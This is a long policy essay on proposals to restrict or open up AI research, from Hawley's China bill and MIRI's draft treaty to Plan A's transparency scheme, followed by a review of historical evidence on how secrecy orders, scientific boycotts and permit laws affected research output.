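U.S. Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. According to his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the bill would prohibit Americans from importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. It would also prohibit American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and from investing in Chinese AI development.

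TechSpot reported that individuals could face a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison under existing export law, and that downloading a DeepSeek model might be enough to incur these penalties. The law firm McGuireWoods noted that the bill's broad definition of AI, which covers systems that perform tasks "such as decision-making, learning from experience, and generating human-like outputs", could arguably include a basic search engine. According to the news site Firstpost, the ban on transferring research might also cover papers and models that an American publishes openly and someone in China then accesses.

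On that reading, the bill would go further than any export rule the United States has applied to AI, since both the fundamental research exemption and the 2025 rule on model weights allowed open publication. A court might read the bill more narrowly, but a professor who could face 20 years in prison for misjudging its scope would have good reason not to publish.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill could hurt the American technical dominance it was meant to protect. The import ban supports their case, because by 2026 Chinese developers were giving away some of the strongest open models. Americans would have lost the right to study their competitors' work while everyone else kept it. A supporter could answer that American money and expertise help Chinese laboratories and that, as the Corson panel found in 1982, practical skill spreads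 through long collaboration. That would justify limits on joint projects in sensitive areas, but not a ban on reading or on all joint research.

In July 2026, the legislation tracker LegiScan still listed the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee, with Hawley as its only sponsor.

### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information "born secret", called it *restricted data*, and let the Atomic Energy Commission release whatever it judged harmless. An idea could be restricted data as soon as a private scientist thought of it, even if the scientist had no government contract.

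*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how Congress might do something similar for AI. Agencies would gain the power to classify certain kinds of AI research, regardless of who did it or where, and publishing that research would carry the same consequences as publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher call the policy sound but do not claim that it should come first.

Their best historical example predates the Act. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues voluntarily withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite an excellent material for controlling a nuclear reaction. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the correct measurement may have delayed the German programme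 by years. However, the secrecy worked only because the Germans made a mistake that an open literature would have corrected, and the basic science of fission was already public.

The government tested its power over restricted data in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, but the government argued that his article was still restricted data. Judge Robert Warren stopped publication in March. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, whereas a mistaken ruling for it might help to bring about nuclear annihilation.

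In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they arise.

Supporters of classification can cite the Progressive case, in which a judge accepted that Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb might do irreparable harm. But his order delayed publication by only about six months, and the attention it drew probably encouraged others to work out the bomb's design. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article, but that is weak reassurance about AI. A bomb also requires rare materials and a large industry, while someone who reads about a better training method may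 need only chips they already have.

A court would probably be harder to persuade about AI. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat classification as a prior restraint, which the government can defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A paper that makes training 20 per cent cheaper is unlikely to pass that test. It might bring a dangerous model closer by a few months, but several other people would have to act before anyone came to harm. The argument about computing concerns the slow accumulation of such papers, so the law would protect most of the research the policy is meant to stop.

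Classification also stops researchers from sharing their work but lets them continue it. The Manhattan Project, for example, was secret and moved very fast. Mark and Scher say that secrecy would help the United States stay ahead of its rivals. That may be true, but a government that classified AI research for that reason would want its own laboratories to work quickly.

### MIRI's draft agreement

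The MIRI draft would stop the work itself, in every country that joined. Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", the draft's abbreviation for artificial superintelligence, or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computing it needs
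- ways to train a model outside monitored facilities, for example by spreading the work over many sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general AI abilities. A technical body would sort restricted work into controlled research, which scientists could do under monitoring, and prohibited research. Member states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

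The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council above this body, and each could veto its decisions. In an urgent case, the body's director could redraw the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Researchers could ask for a clarification or a different boundary, but Article VIII sets no deadline for the answer. Only governments could use the dispute procedure, so a chemist whose project the body had wrongly classed as prohibited would depend on her own government to take up the matter.

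American and Chinese inspectors would also both have to approve in writing each training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and developers could use only techniques on an official whitelist. A new technique would be forbidden in these runs until the body added it to the list, which is a justification requirement in the full sense. Runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission.

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and admit that theirs would have to be somewhat broad within AI. They expect the halt to last perhaps decades. They concede that no government is yet willing to sign, and propose a staged version that begins with transparency measures.

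### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants a deal between the United States and China, but would make research public. Its proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, is a scenario called *AI 2040* in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the first two principles are buying time and "total research transparency".

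A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, explains the arrangement. Companies would do frontier research in special data centres, under American and Chinese monitors. Almost everything a researcher could see there, including code, experiments and training methods, would be open to the public, and anyone could buy computing time to run their own experiments. The weights would stay secret even from the researchers. To make them hard to steal, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte of information per second, with a public copy of all of it. (A model of one terabyte could still leave in about 12 days if a thief disguised it and used the whole channel, so the limit mainly gives the monitors time to notice.)

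The governments would then discuss what they saw and ban particular methods. One candidate is "neuralese", a way of building models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words that people can check. According to the plan, publicity would itself discourage such work, because a company that took the risk would have to share the benefit with its competitors at once. This is a targeted restriction within frontier research, since a method stays legal until the governments agree to ban it.

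The obvious weakness of this design is that a method is already public worldwide by the time the governments ban it. The supplement compares the design with two more secretive ones and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects. The last column shows the gain those projects would get from each leak if researchers made a 27-fold gain and the leaked share applied to the logarithm of that gain.

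| Arrangement | Share of progress leaked | Gain for a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Everything public | 67 per cent | 9-fold |
| Researchers work inside a secure site but go home | 47 per cent | 5-fold |
| Researchers live on site and cannot communicate | 14 per cent | 1.6-fold |

The paper acknowledges that its authors are not security experts. If their guesses are even roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects much less than one might expect, because researchers remember what they have learned, and only keeping researchers in near-imprisonment works well. The authors accept the leaks because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects, and they want to limit how many new methods companies discover in the first place.

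Ajeya Cotra has worked under a justification requirement at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, where she helped to run a 2026 study of risks at four AI companies. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026), she complains that outside evaluators have to explain in advance how each piece of information they want to publish bears on the risk of losing control of AI, which leaves no room to discover problems nobody had thought of. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of the evidence. She likes Plan A's transparency but doubts that it will happen, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

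### Drawing the line around capability research

The transformer is a good test of whether officials could recognise dangerous research in time. Google researchers introduced it in a 2017 paper on machine translation. Under the MIRI draft, scientists may freely study specific applications, and translation would look like one. To restrict the paper, an official would have had to foresee that the same design would soon underlie nearly all general-purpose AI. A ban on every efficient new method for handling text would have covered the transformer, along with hundreds of papers that led nowhere.

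A rule like the draft's may be useful even if its boundaries are vague. Much capability research at large laboratories is easy to recognise, such as a company's project to train its next general model at half the cost. But the argument for restricting ideas depends heavily on surprising discoveries, which are the hardest to classify beforehand.

Safety research also overlaps with capability research. Developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, a method that safety researchers helped develop so that models would do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A ban on methods that greatly increase what a model of a given size can do might have stopped this work.

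The MIRI draft allows special permission for training runs used in safety evaluations but no general exemption for safety research. Such an exemption would be easy to abuse, since a company could describe almost any improvement in reliability as safety work. Plan A would leave regulators to decide, for instance, whether to allow a design that learns faster but is also easier to understand. Regulators could at least read the research before deciding, but Plan A warns that companies might avoid studies that could embarrass them, because the companies could not hide the results.

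Hawley's bill does not distinguish between safety research and capability research. An American and a Chinese scientist could break the law by working together on detecting deception in AI models, just as they could by building a better model.

### Finding people who break a ban

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can do important work unseen. The MIRI draft relies on there being few experts to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. States would interview these researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers, and could request an inspection of a suspicious site with 24 hours' notice.

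Two large governments could feasibly watch 5,000 people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. If investigators wrongly suspected only 1 per cent of conference attendees, they would have 700 innocent scientists to clear. The paper notes that a small group working on a new kind of AI might escape detection, and this danger is one of its reasons for proposing to restrict research.

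A better argument for a ban is that most researchers want a legal, well-paid job and the respect of their colleagues, so ending funding and publication would stop most of the work even if the police never caught anyone. In the 1990s an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and governments could make similar offers to AI researchers. These measures would probably slow the field a great deal, but they would do less against a state that secretly hired its own scientists. In that case the draft allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities, so a mistaken accusation could start a war.

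Under Plan A, violations in declared research would be easier to catch because thousands of outsiders could search the logs. These searches would not help catch undeclared research, and the plan's openness would help whoever was doing it.

### Who would hold the knowledge

Secrecy gives power to the people who have access. If the government classified the best training methods, only cleared staff at a few companies and agencies would know them, and other scientists could not check those insiders' claims about safety. A company that had already invested in security could use the rules to keep new competitors out.

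Smaller developers already fear that milder measures would entrench the leading companies. In September 2026, after the heads of several of those companies had called for slower progress, NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reported the smaller developers' objections. David Bellamy, who works at an Emirati-backed institute whose open model is, by his estimate, about six months behind the best American ones, expects that in a freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound for any rule that stops newcomers from improving while the leaders keep selling their existing models.

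Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement could help authoritarian governments, since it would centralise chips and track researchers. They consider the present course worse, because whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed them might gain unrivalled power, which as few as one to ten people could control. This comparison is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

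Plan A shares the fear of concentrated power but favours publishing the methods over keeping them secret. Publication would help other companies and countries catch up, and would let outsiders check whether a developer had trained a hidden loyalty into its model. Power would still be unequal, since the owners of the largest data centres could make the best use of public methods, but the leaders would lose the added advantage of secret methods.

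### Openness and mistakes that nobody can correct

In June 2026 Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who had joined the White House as an adviser on AI the year before, supported keeping AI research open. The usual case for openness is that scientists find errors faster when anyone can check the work, and that governments can deal with specific harms as they appear. American aviation safety developed this way, with Congress creating the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

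Mark and Scher use the same example to argue against waiting. The collision killed everyone on both airliners, but the country could still write better rules afterwards. If an AI system more capable than people escaped human control, people might not get that chance. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb.

This answer justifies acting before there is proof of harm, but it does not help an official choose which research to stop. Almost any paper on AI might contribute something to a catastrophe, so the argument applies equally to all of them. Stopping the wrong work can also have irreversible consequences if that work would have revealed how to control a dangerous system in time.

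The disagreement also concerns what AI can become. After Seb Krier, a specialist in AI policy, criticised Plan A, one defender replied in the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that the plan's policies make sense only if AI can become much smarter than people and cause explosive economic growth. People who think this unlikely will see little reason to give up open research. But even the people most afraid of superintelligence disagree about whether it is safer to hide new methods or expose them.

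## What secrecy and permission rules have done to research output

In 1982 the Corson panel argued, mostly from judgement, that the harm secrecy did to American science would outweigh what it protected. Economists have since found better evidence in events that cut some researchers off from knowledge and left others with access. Comparing the two groups over time gives a rough estimate of the effect of losing access, as long as no other change affected only one group. That condition is hard to meet, because governments usually impose secrecy during wars and scares that change research in other ways too.

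### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, with no right of appeal. It issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25, covering subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied how wartime secrecy orders affected the firms that received them. Among those that had patented before the war, he compared firms by the share of their wartime applications ordered secret. Firms with half of their applications in a field ordered secret were about 14 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than firms with almost none ordered secret. For firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the gap was about 34 points,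 and it was still about 20 points in the late 1950s.

The main weakness of this result is that it counts patents, not inventions. A firm that had lost control of its applications might have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks most of the affected firms did less research in these fields, because small firms reacted most even though large firms find it easier to switch to trade secrets.

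He also used citations from later patents to test whether secrecy reduced later inventions by other people. Because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, he compared secret patents by how long they had been hidden, rather than simply comparing them with open ones. An application ordered secret in 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one from 1945 stayed hidden for a few months. Relative to open patents of the same type and year, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed and left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself caused the difference.

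The loss was temporary. It appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded, so Gross describes a lost generation of inventions. Sales at Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, followed a similar course. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about a tenth of the terms from other patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

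Firms that did research for the government during the war were an exception. Their secret patents were later cited as often as expected, and secrecy had no clear effect on their own patenting. These firms had a customer for the work, and they could ask permission to show a secret invention to a reliable supplier. Secrecy may therefore do less harm when the people permitted to know about an idea can still use it and build on it.

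The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret, as officials wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. This doesn't show that Germany or Japan would have used the inventions.

Gross could not determine whether the country invented less overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and they had no clean comparison group. Firms that left a restricted field may also have done useful work elsewhere.

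### Scientists cut off from colleagues abroad

The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and found that the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent, relative to research from home. Scientists still cited the other camp's pre-war work, so the fall was probably due to lost access to new papers rather than a refusal to cite an enemy.

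One study compared the output of scientists whose fields had depended on the best foreign research with that of scientists whose fields had depended on work at home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half.

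War disrupts science in many ways besides cutting off contact. Iaria and colleagues therefore controlled for changes that affected a whole camp or a whole field, checked more than 6,500 obituaries for unequal death rates, and repeated the analysis without chemists, who did the most weapons work. The result held, which makes lost contact a convincing explanation. But the break lasted more than a decade and covered every subject, so it is a better guide to a general ban on exchange between two countries than to a licence for a few items.

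Recent tension between the United States and China has had milder effects. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating American scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 113,000 scientists, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive after the investigations began, especially when papers were weighted by their influence.

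Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found in *Building a Wall Around Science* that, between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme and more likely to study in another English-speaking country. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent. Researchers in China cited American work less, but their average productivity did not fall.

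These studies cannot isolate the effect of any one rule, because investigations, visa problems and public hostility all increased in the same years. But they do suggest that researchers avoid collaboration that is legal but has begun to look risky.

### Easier access to laboratory mice

Geneticists often need mice with particular altered genes, and in the 1990s Du Pont controlled the rights to some of the most useful kinds. Its terms made the mice costly for academics to obtain and share. In the late 1990s the NIH negotiated agreements that eased the terms for some of these mice but not others.

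*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked each kind of mouse to the paper that first described it. It then compared later research on the mice that the agreements made accessible with research on other mice, before and after the agreements. Research using the newly accessible mice increased significantly, mainly because scientists used them to explore a wider range of questions. The published version reports that the change also brought in new researchers.

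The study found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, which is evidence against the usual defence of restrictive terms, that nobody will make new tools without some control over them. However, academics made many of these mice and had reasons other than profit to do so. A company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new AI model might react differently.

This is the cleanest comparison because no war or scare coincided with the agreements. Its main weakness is that citations to mouse papers are only indirect evidence of what laboratories did. Some scientists who took up the newly accessible mice may also have abandoned other projects, so total research may have grown by less than the figures for these mice suggest. The mice were not dangerous, so the study measures how much permission requirements reduced research in a case where they had no security benefit.

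### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress restricted who could possess dangerous pathogens and required laboratories to register and secure them. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counted papers and authors in anthrax and Ebola research before and after the laws. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not restrict, as a comparison.

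More scientists left the restricted fields and more joined them, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Discover reported that the total number of papers still grew and that the laws did not appear to deter newcomers. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist that researchers published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and only 3 afterwards. That is nearly a sixfold rise in cost per paper. CMU Portugal, a research programme linked to the team, put the overall rise for work on restricted pathogens at two- to fivefold.

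The laws are not the only reason for the increase in cost per paper, because Congress also raised spending on defence against biological attack very steeply. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers only doubles, each paper costs five times as much, even without any new rule. New laboratories take years to build, and the extra money may have gone to harder or less promising projects. *Klebsiella* research received no comparable surge in funding, so a comparison with it cannot show how much of the increase was due to the extra money.

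Some of the cost must still have come from the rules, since guards, inspections and background checks are expensive. *Pathogen Security* (2015) reports that the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that such rules might hinder research on vaccines and treatments, and so leave people more vulnerable to the diseases. Papers per dollar also cannot show whether the rules made people more vulnerable, because the measure leaves out any theft or attack that they prevented.

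### Australia's permits

Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* has a permit system that covers much of the technology university engineers and computer scientists work with. The Act applies to everything on the Defence and Strategic Goods List. Part 1 of the list covers military and other lethal technology, and Part 2 covers technology with both civil and military uses. Anyone in Australia who sends listed technology abroad without a required permit, or gives someone abroad access to it, can go to prison for ten years.

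The government added three offences in 2024, with the same maximum penalty:

- giving listed technology to a foreigner inside Australia
- passing on, outside Australia, certain listed goods or technology that came from Australia
- helping foreigners abroad with military technology, for example by training them

A minister may grant a permit if satisfied that the activity would not prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations, so an applicant is refused if the minister is in doubt. The Act eases this burden in several ways. One application can cover a whole project and everyone working on it, the minister must give reasons for refusing a permit, and an independent tribunal can review various decisions.

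Researchers need approval before publishing military technology from Part 1 of the list, so they face a justification requirement. They may publish technology from Part 2 unless the minister sends them a notice forbidding it. The minister must reasonably believe that publication would cause harm, and must give reasons. A notice lasts for at most 12 months, though the minister can issue another. A senior official can also stop publication for up to 90 days while the minister considers the case. The Part 2 rule is a targeted restriction with some of the time limits that American judges required in *Freedman v. Maryland*, although the government does not have to go to court.

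Parliament passed the Act in 2012, but the main offences took effect only in April 2016, after a steering group had overseen trials with universities and other research organisations. The division between the two parts came from those trials, which drew attention to the burden of seeking approval for ordinary civilian research. Amendments in 2015 limited the approval requirement for publication to military technology.

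The government proposed the 2024 offences as part of a closer defence partnership with the United States and Britain. Scientists feared that the law could prevent free discussion at international conferences and force foreign members of Australian laboratories to seek permits, according to Science|Business' *Australia revises export law that could have hit global research collaboration* (2024). Months of lobbying followed, and the *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* excluded technology produced through fundamental research. The Australian Academy of Science, which had campaigned for the change, called the definition of fundamental research appropriate and compatible with the American system.

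To qualify for the exclusion, research must be intended for publication or be of a kind that people ordinarily publish. Its disclosure must also not be restricted for the security or defence purposes of Australia or any other country. Suppose a doctoral student from a country without an exemption joins a radar project in Melbourne. If the team plans to publish its results freely, her supervisor can show her the project's technical data without a permit. But if a defence agency funding the project reserves the right to stop a paper on security grounds, the exclusion no longer applies and her supervisor may need a permit. The American exemption can be lost in the same way.

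The exclusion also applies only to technology, not software. A team can freely share an unpublished method but may need a permit to send a colleague the listed program that implements it, unless another exemption applies. American officials made the same distinction for encryption and joint work with Iranian scientists.

The government waived most permits for exchanges with the United States and Britain, but the University of Newcastle tells its researchers they must notify the authorities before using the waiver. Part of the law's burden on a university is therefore finding out which rule applies, even when no permit is needed.

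The Australian Government (2024) prepared a full impact analysis for the amendments. When it later updated the control list, its export office also asked exporters and researchers how the proposals would affect them. Such exercises record the burdens people expect, but they are less likely to pick up collaborations that nobody starts because the rules look complicated, since no one files an application that could be counted.

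The new offences took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the industry association Ai Group, so it is still early to look for their effect in published papers. A good study would track papers that Australian scientists write with colleagues from non-exempt countries. It could compare listed and unlisted fields before and after that date, and use papers written with colleagues from exempt countries as a further check.

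Even that study would miss much of the harm to research. Most published papers come from fundamental research, which needs no permit, so a fall in their number would mainly show that researchers were being more cautious than the law requires. Projects that do need permits often have military or commercial sponsors and produce fewer papers anyway. To measure the effect on those projects, universities would also have to record permit applications, waiting times and abandoned projects.

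### Why fast progress in AI settles little

AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, although leading companies have published less about their methods. Companies also spent far more on computing in those years, and the resulting gains could easily hide any harm secrecy did to research.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that progress in a year is the growth in computing multiplied by the improvement in methods.

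| Situation | Growth in computing | Improvement in methods | Progress in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research, before the boom | 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Secret research, during the boom | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 10-fold |
| Open research, same spending | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold |
| Open research, lower spending | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |

People can observe only the first two rows, which show progress speeding up from 6-fold to 10-fold after companies stopped publishing, even though secrecy made methods improve more slowly. If the companies had kept publishing and spent the same amount, they would have made the same three years of progress almost three months sooner.

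The example does not prove the case for openness either, because companies might invest less if competitors could copy every new method at once. If the growth in computing fell from 4-fold to 3-fold, as in the last row, open research would be slower than secret research. Nobody knows which of the last two rows is closer to the truth, and the record of AI progress cannot settle the question, because AI development has happened only once.

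Anthrax research is a real example of the same problem. The number of papers was growing, which on its own would have suggested that the new laws had done no harm. Judging by cost per paper alone might have led someone to blame the laws for the effects of a funding boom.

The leading AI companies also still read other people's work. Chinese developers, universities and non-profit institutes continue to publish methods and weights, and staff carry ideas with them when they change employers. A few companies can keep secrets and lose little while everyone else remains open. A law that made the whole field secret would remove this supply of outside ideas, so the companies' success is weak evidence of what such a law would do.

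### Four kinds of harm

"Harm to research" can mean several things, and a rule may cause one without the others. The studies provide evidence on some of these harms but almost none on the rest.

| Harm | Evidence from past rules | What to measure in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slower total progress | Unknown for the wartime secrecy orders | Improvement in ability for a given amount of computing |
| Fewer entrants | Easier terms for mice brought in new researchers, but the pathogen laws did not seem to deter them | New groups that train or study capable models |
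| Less checking of results | None of these studies measured it | How often outsiders test a developer's claims, and how many hold up |
| Research moved abroad | Chinese doctoral students chose other English-speaking countries | Where researchers take jobs and which country's models they build on |

Fast progress at the frontier is weak evidence about the last three. A company can build better models every year while its claims about their safety go untested. Checking matters most where a group has trouble seeing its own mistakes, as with the German physicists' wartime measurement of graphite. Counts of papers and patents detect this harm poorly, because an untested false result adds as much to the total as a true one.

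When research moves abroad, the world's progress may not slow. A student who goes to Toronto instead of Boston can do the same work there, but the United States loses her skill, and American officials lose any influence over how she uses it. A policy meant to preserve a national lead could therefore fail to do so, even if the number of papers published worldwide doesn't fall.

### Which findings apply to AI

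The studies apply to different AI rules. The research on mice is most relevant to open model weights, since both are tools that other scientists need to ask their own questions. It suggests that withholding weights would reduce the variety of research, and that counting only the best models would understate the loss. The research on wartime patents is more relevant to a licence that stops a small company from releasing its product, but it is a poor guide to companies that choose secrecy. Those companies can still sell access to their models and use new methods internally, much as the wartime contractors had a customer for secret work.

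The early secrecy orders delayed patents by about two and a half years on average, which is longer than many AI methods stay useful. But outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 within about six months. When others can rediscover a method that quickly, hiding it does less harm to science but also gives less protection.

Proposals like MIRI's draft treaty aim to reduce capability research, so their supporters would count some of these findings as success. Iaria and colleagues found that the most productive scientists lost the most when they lost contact with the frontier, which is roughly what the draft's supporters would want for capability research. They would also need to know whether safety research would suffer equally, and none of the historical studies separates protective from dangerous research well enough to tell.

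Economists could study AI more directly by copying the method of Murray and colleagues. Developers sometimes release the weights of a model that outsiders could previously use only through the company's service. Economists could count the papers that use such a model before and after the release, and compare them with papers on similar models that stayed closed. Companies choose which models to release, and may give away those that have already lost their commercial value, so economists would have to account for this. They would also need to check whether the release led to new research or only drew scientists away from other models.
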